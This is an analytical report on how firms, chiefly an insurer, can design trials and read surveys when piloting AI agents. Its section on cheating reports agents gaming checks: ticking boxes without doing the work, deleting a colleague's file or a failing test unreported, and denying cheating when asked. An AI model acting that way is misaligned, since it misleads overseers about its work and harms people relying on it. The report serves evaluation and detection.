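θ = (measured rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With a measured rate of 95%, a *q*₁ of 1 and a *q*₀ of 0.5, the formula gives 90%. To estimate *q*₀ and *q*₁, people have to mark some of the same decisions as the AI grader. If the insurer estimated *q*₀ from 20 wrong decisions, the standard error of the corrected rate would be about 3.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the uncorrected rate. At a true rate of 90%, staff would have to check about 200 decisions to find 20 wrong ones, as many as in the whole pilot. An AI grader therefore saves little work in a pilot this small unless the insurer already knows how often the grader makes mistakes.

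### Agents that cheat

Some errors are hard to catch because the agent has produced exactly what the grader looks for. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines this *reward hacking* as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The paper warns that both human inspectors and AI graders can be unreliable at detecting it.

Agents differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Someone who checked only the free space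 would have counted this as a success.

These percentages are imprecise and do not predict how often an agent will cheat on insurance claims. Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, had a rate of 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also has a commercial interest because it sells private tests to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the models differ so much that a pilot that checks only whether the work appears done can favour the wrong agent.

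Suppose one vendor's agent handles 90% of claims properly and passes the rest to staff. A rival's agent handles 85% properly, passes on 3%, and on the other 12% ticks the "invoice verified" box without opening the invoice. If the insurer counts every closed claim with all its boxes ticked as a success, it will measure 90% for the first agent and 97% for the second, and would then choose the second, which would close 6,000 claims a year without checking the invoice.

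Kouremetis (2026) measured this kind of inflation in *Every Model Cheats* by auditing 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%, but excluding passes that involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution, lowered it to 26.1%. Strict warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning.

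An insurer that tests its agent on old claims could accidentally make it easy to cheat, because the claims system may still contain the amount staff eventually paid. NIST, the American standards agency, calls it *solution contamination* when an agent relies on information it wouldn't have in real use. To prevent this, the insurer would need to hide everything staff added after the date when the agent is supposed to decide.

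Cheating may be less common in everyday work. Zhang (2026) found in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one that it failed to convert. At the same rate, the insurer's pilot would contain about four such claims, and full use would produce about 1,000 a year.

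Cheating can also spread between agents that see each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work, and 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% cheated. If an insurer lets its agents consult earlier decisions as examples, a false invoice check could spread in the same way.

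Asking the agent whether it cheated is a poor safeguard. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). The institute used another language model to search the full records of the models' actions, and it treats its counts as minimums because that search can miss cases. The insurer could also plant a few claims in which the invoice contradicts the claim form. An agent that approves them without comment has probably not read the invoice.

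## What firms learn from other firms' pilots

Besides its own 200 claims, the insurer can use other insurers' results with the same agent as evidence, and these cost it nothing. But if every firm counts on learning from the others, too few will run the first pilots. And firms often publish a survey percentage or a success story, and the insurer can't tell from either how often an agent fails.

### Waiting for others to go first

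The open-minded insurer from the earlier example expects to gain $114,000 a year, so each month of delay costs it about $9,500. It has little reason to wait for other firms' success rates, since even perfect knowledge of its own agent's rate would be worth only a few thousand dollars. News of severe failures could be worth much more. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent fails severely on 1 in 1,000 claims, and that an audit would reveal this only after six months, by which time 25 such failures would have cost $2.5 million. On average, this risk costs the insurer $25,000, so if other insurers will finish their audits next month, it should wait for them.

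*Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) models what happens when everyone reasons this way. A large number of identical potential adopters face an innovation that is either good (value 1) or bad (value −1). All of them believe it is good with probability *p*, and none can reverse adoption. If the innovation is bad, each new adopter may have a public breakdown, which proves to everyone that it is bad. The more people adopt without a breakdown, the more optimistic the rest become.

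The simplest version has no outside source of news and lets people adopt at any moment. If *n* people adopt per unit of time, news of a breakdown arrives at the rate λn when the innovation is bad. Someone who waits for a short time dt faces a cost and a benefit:

1. The expected payoff from adopting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Delaying it costs r(2p − 1)dt, where *r* is the discount rate.
2. A breakdown becomes public in that time with probability (1 − p)λn dt, and the person who waited avoids a loss of 1.

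People are indifferent between adopting and waiting when the two are equal, which gives

n = r(2p − 1) / [λ(1 − p)]

If more people than this adopted, waiting would become the better choice and some would hold back. Adoption therefore starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows. Between *p* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.9, the number of new adopters per unit of time rises sixteenfold. In the full model, people get only occasional chances to adopt. Eventually everyone who has not yet adopted does so at their next chance, and growth slows as fewer people remain. The result is the S-shaped curve that researchers have observed for many innovations.

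Under this formula, if each breakdown becomes twice as likely to reach the public, λ doubles and *n* halves, so news arrives no faster than before, although fewer people have adopted. Frick and Ishii prove that as long as some people are holding back, better sharing slows adoption and leaves the average adopter no better off. An unusually impatient adopter can be worse off. If people coordinated their decisions, better sharing would always help.

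People who are willing to adopt wait only if they might learn something that would change their minds. In the model, if successes became public but breakdowns did not, they would gain nothing by waiting and would not hold back. Similarly, a firm that is already willing to adopt has no reason to wait for a vendor's success stories, but a cautious firm has reason to wait for reports of severe failures.

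Frick and Ishii cite two studies of farmers that fit their account. In Mozambique, farmers who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to adopt it early themselves. Rice growers in India learn little from their neighbours because their plots differ so much, and they experimented more than wheat growers did.

Firms probably have less reason to wait with AI agents than in the model, because they can usually switch an agent off and can run a small pilot without committing themselves. Another insurer's results may also be a poor guide, because its claims, instructions and data connections differ.

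### Copying without seeing the results

A firm can often see that its competitors have adopted an agent but not how well it performed. In 1992, Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people in this position can all copy the same mistake.

Suppose insurers decide in turn whether to adopt an agent that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private pilot that gives the correct result 70% of the time, and each can see what earlier insurers decided. The first insurer follows its own result. If the second insurer's result conflicts with the first's decision, the evidence is balanced, and the second also follows its own result. But if the first two both adopt, the third should adopt even after a bad pilot, because two favourable results outweigh one unfavourable result. Later insurers therefore can't infer the third's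 pilot result from its decision, so the fourth insurer is in the same position as the third, and so is every insurer after it.

Such a run begins as soon as adoptions outnumber rejections by two, or the reverse. For a bad agent, the probability that the run goes towards adoption is

0.3² / (0.3² + 0.7²) = 16%

This probability stays the same however many insurers follow. A hundred adoptions may therefore contain no more information than two pilots. If all 100 insurers published their pilot results instead, the majority of results would be misleading less than once in 10,000 times.

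Surveys of managers' expectations can encourage this kind of copying. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 74% of leaders expected firms to rebuild nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years. An insurer that reads this learns about other firms' plans, which may be based on what those firms think everyone else is doing.

### What a hundred pilots would show together

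Pooling is most useful for severe failures, which usually don't occur in a single pilot. Suppose 100 insurers each try the same agent on 200 claims, and its true rate of severe failures is 1 in 1,000. About 82 of them would see none, by the earlier calculation for a clean pilot. About 16 would see one, and about two would see more. An insurer that saw one would estimate a rate of 1 in 200, which is five times too high, so none of the 100 could estimate the rate accurately from its own pilot.

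Together the insurers have 20,000 claims and about 20 severe failures. If there are exactly 20, the 95% interval for the rate implies 31 to 77 severe failures in a year of 50,000 claims. A single insurer whose pilot had no severe failures can conclude only that its yearly number would be below about 740.

Pooling works only if insurers share their results, good or bad. If only the 82 insurers with no severe failures shared theirs, the pool would contain 16,400 claims, and the rule of three would put the severe failure rate below about 1 in 5,500, when it is really 1 in 1,000. If only the other 18 shared theirs, with 20 severe failures in 3,600 claims, the estimate would be more than five times too high.

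The insurers should also record where each failure happened. The same 20 failures could come from ten insurers whose agents fail on 1 claim in 100, perhaps because of a faulty connection to their policy databases, while the other 90 have no problem. About nine insurers would then see any severe failures, compared with 18 if all had the same rate. The pooled average would understate the risk for the ten insurers and overstate it for the other 90, but an insurer that knew which group it resembled could act on that information.

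### Why the information stays private

An insurer that discloses a severe failure may lose customers, face questions from regulators and be sued by people who lost money, while the benefit goes to other insurers, including its competitors. Claims also contain personal data, so preparing them for outsiders takes legal work. The vendor may be the only party that hears about all 20 failures, but it has a reason to keep them quiet because it is selling the product. Klarna's failure became widely known only after an executive spoke about it, and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia's only after a union took the case to a tribunal.

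Several organizations collect reports of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020 and accepts reports from anyone, but draws heavily on news articles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically picks out incidents from the news. Neither is likely to include a forged invoice that an insurer paid and quietly wrote off. Neither counts the cases that agents handled without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. In 2024 MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, launched a scheme that lets companies exchange anonymized reports, but companies don't have to take part.

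Legal duties to report AI incidents mostly concern more serious harm. The EU's AI Act contains a duty for providers of high-risk systems to tell the authorities about serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or violations of fundamental rights. An agent that settles car-repair claims would probably not count as high-risk. A 2025 California law requires developers of the most advanced models, but not insurers that only use them, to report critical safety incidents to the state.

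Transport has older reporting systems. Since 2021, American regulators have required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving, and they publish the reports. The reports don't include the miles each company drove without a crash, so readers need that figure from the company itself. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. These reports can reveal that a problem exists but not how common it is, because reporting is voluntary. If another firm similarly reported that its AI agent had started to ignore deductibles after an update, an insurer could check its own agent for the same fault in an afternoon.

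### What surveys of AI projects count

Because results from individual cases are scarce, firms often turn to surveys. In the best-known ones, managers report how far their projects have progressed or whether the projects have made money, but not how often an agent handles a case correctly.

*The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report from the NANDA project at MIT, became famous for the claim that 95% of corporate AI pilots fail. Wiblin (2026), a podcast host, points out that the 5% that succeeded are a share of all the organizations in the study, not just those that ran a pilot. About 60% had looked into custom AI tools, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into successful use. By this count, a quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded.

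The report also set a high standard, counting a tool as successful only if it had a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit within six months. If the insurer's agent earned $150,000 a year, as its pilot suggested, it would earn $75,000 in six months, too little to notice in the accounts of a company with a profit of $50 million.

The sample was small, with 52 interviews and 153 survey responses. Wiblin infers that the 5% comes from the interviews and represents two or three organizations. If it was three out of 52, the 95% interval runs from 2% to 16%. His own figure of a quarter is no more certain. If ten organizations ran pilots and three succeeded, the interval for the success rate is 11% to 60%. He also objects that all four authors were developing or selling the kind of agent technology the report recommends as the remedy.

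*Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption*, a review of several such surveys, treats the NANDA report more favorably. It accepts that the business leaders sincerely saw employees' unwillingness to adopt new tools as the main obstacle, and suggests that employees may have good reason to be unwilling if the tools are unreliable. This is plausible, since staff at over 90% of the same companies regularly used tools such as ChatGPT, but the NANDA report can't confirm it because it didn't measure reliability.

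Other surveys give much more favorable figures. G2, a software review company, surveyed more than 1,300 business decision-makers in 2025 and found that 57% of companies had agents in production, according to VentureBeat's *What MIT got wrong about AI agents*. Different definitions of an agent probably explain part of the gap. *Enterprise agents struggle* notes that a Google Cloud report counted ChatGPT and Copilot as agents, whereas McKinsey excluded such off-the-shelf tools and found that fewer than 10% of respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage.

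A survey of how many firms are piloting or using agents at a given time doesn't show how many pilots succeed. Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026* reported that 38% of organizations were piloting agents and 11% were using them in production. The firms in the 38% had not yet decided whether to put their agents into production, so these figures don't show how many pilots fail. Another Deloitte figure comes closer to a success rate: 25% of respondents had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production. But it covers all kinds of AI and counts large and small experiments equally.

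### Comparing one survey with the next

Firms also look to repeated surveys for trends. *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey's latest survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents from companies with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organization was scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller companies, the share stayed at 22%.

Chance alone can't easily explain the rise. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports 1,719 responses from 97 countries, collected in May and June 2026. About 620 of the respondents (36%) were at large companies, enough to measure a share of 40% to within four points if they were a random sample. The previous survey, described in McKinsey's *Agentic AI advances*, had 1,993 participants.

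A change in who answered the survey could still explain part of the rise. Combining the two sizes of company gives an overall share of about 28% in 2026. If half of the respondents had come from large companies, instead of 36%, the overall share would have been 31%, even though no company had changed what it did. McKinsey avoids this problem by reporting the two groups separately, but similar shifts between industries or countries could affect the results within each group.

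The 40% figure is also a poor guide to any one type of work. Across all respondents, only 12% reported scaling agents in IT, the most common function, and 3% in manufacturing. And a company can roll out agents widely before it knows how often they fail.

VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, surveys companies every month or so, and its results can change a lot between surveys. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports how many companies let agents change live systems after automated checks, without human approval. Among respondents whose organizations use autonomous agents, the share that already allowed some such changes or planned to within a year fell from 75% in July 2026 to 56% in August, when 32% already allowed them and 24% were working towards it. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

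In August, about 118 of the 140 respondents were at organizations with agents, so the 56% has a margin of error of about nine points. A fall of 19 points is more than chance would normally produce in random samples of this size. Final purchasing decision-makers rose from 44% to 53% of respondents, but they were more favourable than other respondents in both months, so this should have raised the overall share by about two points. Among these decision-makers alone, the share fell from 88% to 61%.

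Plumb therefore sees a meaningful shift among the organizations surveyed, but she cautions that the two samples were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. She also reports that the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in a single month. Companies rarely change their software that quickly, so the two groups may have been quite different.

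The June figures make the trend look even less steady. Okoone's *Enterprise AI faces an evaluation gap* gives a figure of 66% for that month, but its 157 respondents may include organizations without agents. If those organizations are counted, the August figure would be 47% instead of 56%. According to a summary of VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, the share of organizations that fully trusted automated checks nearly tripled between June and July, from only 5%, or about eight respondents, although reported failures did not change. VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies again to find out whether they are changing their minds.

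In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organizations test AI before release said at least one agent or other AI feature had passed the tests and then failed in front of customers within the past year. Passing internal tests therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature will work for customers, but 61% is not the share of releases that fail. If each release had only a 5% chance of such a failure, a company with 18 releases a year would have a 60% chance of seeing at least one.

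### Accounts by early adopters

Individual companies can describe what they did in more detail than a survey allows. Lazzaro (2026) interviewed managers at Adobe, Salesforce, the technology services company Kyndryl and the mining company Freeport-McMoRan for the Fortune article *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*.

Two of the firms began by using agents too widely. Salesforce cut back from hundreds of agents to a few that it believed would bring specific benefits. Kyndryl spent its first year counting agents, then decided the count was uninformative and focused instead on how whole business processes worked.

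Freeport-McMoRan was more selective from the start. It looked for work that was frequent, laborious and dependent on data, and now uses agents in around ten areas. One is processing sales invoices, which are complicated because the price depends on the by-products in each load of material. In six months, agents handled about $500 million in invoices for one product line. The company reports significant savings and plans to extend the system to other lines.

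This is the most relevant of the four accounts for an insurer because it describes a limited trial followed by a decision to expand. But the article gives no error rate. If the agents had billed 0.1% of the total incorrectly, the errors would have totaled $500,000. The insurer also can't tell whether invoices for the other products are harder.

All four companies concluded that firms should start from a specific business problem, involve both technical and business staff, and measure the financial return. This may be good advice, but Fortune chose the companies from those that ranked highest for their use of agents. Companies that followed the same advice and gave up on agents would not appear in the article. Adobe and Salesforce also sell agents, so they have a reason to present their setbacks as lessons they have since learned.

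### Where "88% of pilots fail" comes from

The widely repeated claim that 88% of AI pilots fail most likely comes from a set of averages from the market research company IDC. The Europe and Middle East edition of Lenovo's *CIO Playbook 2025* (2025) shows 41 AI proofs of concept next to 5 production launches. It credits these numbers to a 2024 IDC survey, which is separate from the playbook's own survey of 620 managers. Five out of 41 is 12%, which leaves 88%.

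Several versions circulate, perhaps because IDC surveyed more than once and Lenovo published regional editions. The one with 33 proofs of concept comes from a blog post by the vendor SoftwareSeni, *Why 88 to 95 Percent of Enterprise AI Pilots Never Reach Production*. IDC's *Time to Make the AI Pivot* (2024) has the earliest version, and IDC's *Time for the AI Pivot* (2025) has a later one.

| Source | Proofs of concept | In production | Share in production |
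|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, August 2024 | Dozens | Fewer than six "so far" | Not given |
| Lenovo, February 2025 | 41 | 5 | 12% |
| IDC, 2025 | About 37 | About 5 | 14% |
| SoftwareSeni | 33 | 4 | 12% |

The 88% figure changed meaning as it spread. IDC wrote in 2024 that companies had put fewer than six projects into production *so far*. By April 2025, the headline of an interview with a Lenovo manager, *88% of AI projects never leave the lab* (Mhashilkar, 2025), had changed "so far" to "never". *88% of AI Agent Pilots Never Reach Production*, a blog post by wowhow, applies the figure to agents and attributes it to a 2026 study by Anaconda and Forrester Consulting. That attribution is hard to confirm, and an unrelated study is unlikely to have found exactly the same percentage. IDC's figures concerned AI projects in general, at a time when few companies used agents.

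The words "so far" matter because projects take time. Suppose a company starts one pilot at the end of every month, takes a year to decide on each, and adopts half of them. After 18 months it has started 18 pilots, decided on six and adopted three, so 17% are in production. After 30 months the share is 30%, even though the true success rate was 50% throughout.

Such delays may explain part of a later jump in IDC's figures. In the 2026 edition of the playbook, Lenovo reports that 46% of proofs of concept have reached production. ITdaily's *From test to production and a love of hybrid* quotes Ewa Zbrorowska, a research director at IDC, who compares this with barely 10% the year before. Projects may also have become more successful, or IDC may have asked different companies or worded the question differently. Whatever the reason, the 88% is out of date, because its source has replaced it.

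### When stopping a pilot is the right result

Zbrorowska also said that 10% was not bad for tests that didn't commit companies to anything. A pilot helps a firm decide, and a decision to stop can be worth a lot of money. Nearly all companies that had adopted AI said it had met or exceeded their expectations, according to the same playbook that showed only 5 of 41 projects in production.

Suppose the insurer pilots ten different agents at a cost of $10,000 each. Only 12% of such agents would earn it $150,000 a year, and the rest would each lose it $231,000 a year. If every pilot leads to the right decision, the average return per pilot is 0.12 × $150,000, or $18,000, in the first year. This is more than the pilot costs, so the insurer comes out ahead even though it rejects 88% of the agents it tests. If it adopted all ten without testing, it could expect to lose about $1.9 million a year.

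A much higher adoption rate could be a warning sign, because a firm that adopts every agent it pilots may be testing only agents it was already sure about, or ignoring bad results. A pilot fails when it leads to the wrong decision or to none at all, for example because the sponsor left or nobody had agreed on what result would justify adoption. The surveys behind the 88% and 95% figures don't separate such failures from projects that a firm stopped for good reason.

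Surveys may also count a partial success as a failure. This could happen if the insurer profitably limited the agent to simple claims and a manager told a survey that the agent had not reached full-scale use.

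## Trial designs that give better evidence

The insurer can avoid many of these distortions by designing its trial differently, often without testing more claims. Before the trial, it should write down what counts as a correct decision and which result would justify adoption. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software that routes work between agents, recommends setting such criteria in advance. Its examples include a lower bound on the success rate and a maximum cost per successful case.

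### Choosing which claims to test

A random draw of 200 from last year's 50,000 claims would have roughly the same mix of tasks as full use. If success rates matched those in the pilot, the estimated success rate for full use would have a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The insurer would get a better estimate from stratified sampling, which means sorting the claims by kind, drawing a random sample of each kind, and weighting the results by how common each kind is in full use.

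Let Wₖ be the share of kind *k* in full use, pₖ the agent's success rate on it and nₖ the number of such claims in the trial. A single result has a standard deviation of Sₖ = √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)), so the weighted estimate has variance

Σₖ Wₖ²Sₖ² / nₖ

One more claim of kind *k* lowers this by about Wₖ²Sₖ²/nₖ². If another hard claim would lower it by more than another simple one, the insurer should swap a simple claim for a hard one. No swap helps once nₖ is proportional to WₖSₖ. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule, called Neyman allocation, to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

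| Kind of claim | Share in full use (W) | Standard deviation (S) | W × S | Claims in the original pilot | Claims under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 50% | 0.11 | 0.056 | 160 | 43 |
| Medium | 30% | 0.34 | 0.102 | 30 | 80 |
| Hard | 20% | 0.49 | 0.098 | 10 | 77 |

The new split cuts the standard error of the full-use estimate from 3.6 points to 1.8. If the success rates were the same, the interval would run from about 84% to 91%. The insurer could then rule out a profit from giving the agent every claim, which it could not do with the original pilot.

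The rule requires the standard deviations, which the insurer doesn't know beforehand. If the insurer estimated them from 20 claims of each kind and the agent got all 20 simple ones right, the estimate for simple claims would be zero and the rule would assign no more simple claims. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) cites a proof that noise in a small first sample can make the rule less efficient than a balanced split. In this example, testing equal numbers of each kind would give a standard error of 1.9 points, almost as low as the rule's, without having to estimate the standard deviations first.

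The gain also depends on how much the kinds differ. For the insurer, the rule reduces the variance by 41% compared with a random draw. On a knowledge test for language models, *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reported a reduction in mean squared error of only about 16%.

The split that best estimates the overall success rate may be a poor choice for other decisions. With only 43 simple claims, even if the agent got all of them right, the interval for their success rate would start at 91.8%, just below the break-even rate of 92%. An insurer that expects to give the agent only simple claims learns more from the original pilot, which had 160 of them.

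A very small trial may even work better if its cases don't match the task mix. In *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) model a small trial that leads to a larger one only if its result is statistically significant. The best first trial resembles the target population if the budget is large, but tests a single group if the budget is very small, because random noise then does more harm than a mismatch. The best group to test depends on how large an effect the researchers expect in it, how well that effect predicts the effect in other groups, and what each case costs. An insurer that can afford to test only 40 claims could therefore reasonably test only simple ones, provided it runs a second trial before giving the agent any other kind.

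### Running the agent beside the staff

The insurer can next run the agent on new claims as they arrive, while staff decide them as usual. Engineers call this shadow mode, and medical researchers call it a silent trial. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) defines it as running an agent on real inputs while blocking all its side effects. The agent has to deal with today's incomplete files and invoice formats, but its mistakes don't affect any claims.

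A hospital team in Toronto tried this with a model it had trained to predict from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, the model had scored an AUROC of 0.90, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery than to one that did not.

In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues ran the model on 523 kidneys of new patients without showing doctors the predictions. The score fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model predicted surgery for every kidney. The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for the affected side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. After the team converted the images, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a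 second silent trial.

An insurer that tests an agent only on archived claims could miss a similar problem if the archive stores invoices differently from the live system. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a case study of AI agents that control robots, tests in an isolated environment caught 60% of the faults found in updates, and shadow mode caught the other 40%.

Many silent trials leave out the most important check, which is comparing the model's output with what was true of the patients in the clinic where the trial ran. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials. Most reported technical scores, but far fewer made this comparison. These trials have no formal guidelines, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026).

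If the insurer took a similar shortcut and counted how often the agent agrees with staff, a perfect agent would score only 90.5%, because staff get the other 9.5% of claims wrong. Someone has to work out the correct decision on every claim where the agent and staff disagree, and on a random sample of those where they agree, since they may both be wrong.

*The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide for small and medium-sized companies, points out that parallel running can also expose work that staff do without recording it. For example, a claims handler may routinely phone a garage about an illegible invoice, a step missing from the agent's instructions.

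Blocking the agent's actions limits what the insurer can learn. If the agent asks a customer for a missing document, the message isn't sent and the claim stops there. The insurer also can't observe how customers react to the agent's decisions, or how staff behave once they depend on it.

### Comparison with people and random assignment

Staff decisions on the same claims provide a human baseline, as long as graders judge both by the same standard and don't know who made which decision. Suppose the agent is right on 87.4% of claims and staff on 90.5%, as in the earlier estimates, and both get the same 5% wrong. The insurer would need about 970 claims for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it instead gave each claim to either the agent or staff, it would need about 1,600 claims for each, because one might get harder claims by chance.

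The additional claims may still be worthwhile, because random assignment lets the insurer measure how long claims take, how many customers complain and how much work comes back to staff. A computer should assign each claim on arrival. The insurer should count the claim under its original assignment even if the agent passes it to a person. Otherwise, the agent would look better the more hard claims it passed on.

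People who work side by side influence each other, so the insurer may prefer to assign the agent to whole teams. *MetaRoute-Bench* suggests a stepped-wedge design when a simple randomized comparison is impractical. Every team eventually gets the agent, but in a random order, so teams still waiting serve as a comparison. But with eight teams, the insurer has only eight units to compare, no matter how many claims each team handles.

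Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, tests its agents with simulated customers before real customers use them. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models play the customers and software simulates the replies of the bank's systems, so the agent can complete whole conversations without touching an account. The bank tested 29 configurations of its card-support agent in over 16,000 simulated conversations, then compared the one it selected with the current version in a live test. The share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person rose by 8.8 percentage points, and satisfaction did not change significantly.

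The live test gave a fair estimate because it used new customers, so a lucky score in the simulation could not inflate it. The simulation was only roughly realistic. Customers wrote at most 50 words in 89% of real conversations but in 22% of simulated ones. When Alcobaça and colleagues simulated four versions the bank had already used, they ranked the best and worst correctly but swapped the middle two. The simulation also did not test the bank's real systems. Nubank compared each new agent with an older one, not with its staff. A customer who doesn't ask for a person may also still have received a wrong answer.

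### Testing faults and dangerous cases

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) points out that most tests of how agents use tools assume the tools respond correctly and on time. In full use, databases fail or return outdated records. Testers can cause such faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. *AgentCheck* (2026) applied 12 types of fault to five agents, ten times each. The agents passed 92% of the tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data. Bad data, such as a wrong policy limit, is harder to notice than a crash, which usually produces an error message.

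A lost confirmation is especially a problem for an agent that makes payments. If the insurer's agent orders a payment and the connection drops before the reply arrives, trying again may pay the customer twice, while assuming success may leave the customer unpaid. A common remedy is to give each payment a unique key so that the payment system ignores a second order with the same key, which programmers call idempotency.

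Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed a test system after an agent's action and then sent the same action again. Simpler set-ups repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases, while a full set of safeguards never did. When the system had idempotency, which stops a repeated request from taking effect twice, but didn't check the other system's records afterwards, no action was repeated. However, the outcome remained unclear in all 100 crashes that followed an action. An insurer with this set-up would avoid double payments but wouldn't know which customers it had paid. The full safeguards also reduced the system's speed to about a seventh. Xu used 24 constructed cases on a single machine, so the failure counts don't predict how often an insurer would have this problem.

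Testers should also record what the agent could have known. *SSCBench* (2026) explains that two runs can have the same fault and outcome even though only one gave the agent a chance to notice the error. For example, if a tester inserts a wrong policy limit, an agent that later opens the policy should notice the contradiction. But if the agent has no other source for the limit, the test provides little evidence about its judgment.

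The same treatment suits dangerous cases, which are rare in a random sample. Suppose the insurer knows that 1 claim in 1,000 is a large one with a forged invoice. It plants 100 such claims in a test, and the agent catches them all. By the rule of three, the agent misses at most 3% of them, so it would pay a large forged claim on at most 3 in 100,000 claims. That is the insurer's break-even rate for severe failures, and a random sample would need about 100,000 claims to show it.

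This works only if the insurer's figure of 1 in 1,000 is right and its planted forgeries are as hard to detect as real ones. It also tests only for dangers that somebody thought of, so an agent that passes every forgery test may still delete records.

### Choosing a review rule and testing it on new cases

Many firms will have people review only the cases on which the agent seems unsure. The firm has to decide where to draw the line, and a line that works well on the cases used to choose it may work less well on others. READY, a procedure that the AI data and evaluation company Scale AI published in September 2026, is designed to prevent this. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, describe these steps:

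1. The firm defines success, sets a target for the share of cases that must end correctly, and collects representative cases with known answers.
2. The agent handles each case. The firm records whether it succeeded and how confident it was.
3. On one set of cases, the firm chooses the confidence level above which it will accept the agent's result without review. It picks the level that requires the least review while meeting the target, if possible with some margin.
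4. The firm freezes this rule and applies it to a second set of cases that played no part in the choice.
5. The system qualifies only if the lower 95% confidence bound for its success rate on the second set reaches the target.

The observed rate must therefore exceed the target by some margin. If an agent gets 190 of 200 claims right, the lower bound is just under 92%, so it would miss a target of 95%. To qualify, it could make at most four errors in 200. Good agents often fail this test when the sample is small. An agent whose true accuracy is 97% would qualify only 28% of the time with 200 held-out claims, but 94% of the time with 1,000.

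If the firm changes the rule after seeing the second set of results, it needs new cases for another test. Testing several vendors also raises the chance that one qualifies by luck. If five are all just below the target, the chance that at least one qualifies is up to 23%.

The success rate of the agent and its reviewers together is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where *c* is the share of cases that the firm accepts without review, *a* is the agent's success rate on those, and *h* is the success rate on the cases that people review.

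Chatrath and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 AI systems that audited patient records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The researchers used 375 cases to choose each system's review rule and another 375 to test it. On the first set, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But for the systems to qualify at a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

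Sonnet 5 needed less review because its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. The firm could accept 70.4% of the model's results without review, and about 84% of those were right. With a success rate of 90% on the reviewed cases, the formula gives 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.9, or about 86%, with a lower bound of 82.6%.

GLM-5.2 needed review on only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2%, slightly above the target, but it failed because the lower bound on its score was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels, and it qualified only because its rule sent every case to a person. Such coarse levels also make the review shares hard to compare. Qwen-3.7-Plus's confidence was more informative than that of the equally accurate MiniMax-M3, but it needed nearly twice as much review because the nearest available cut-off put its score far above the target.

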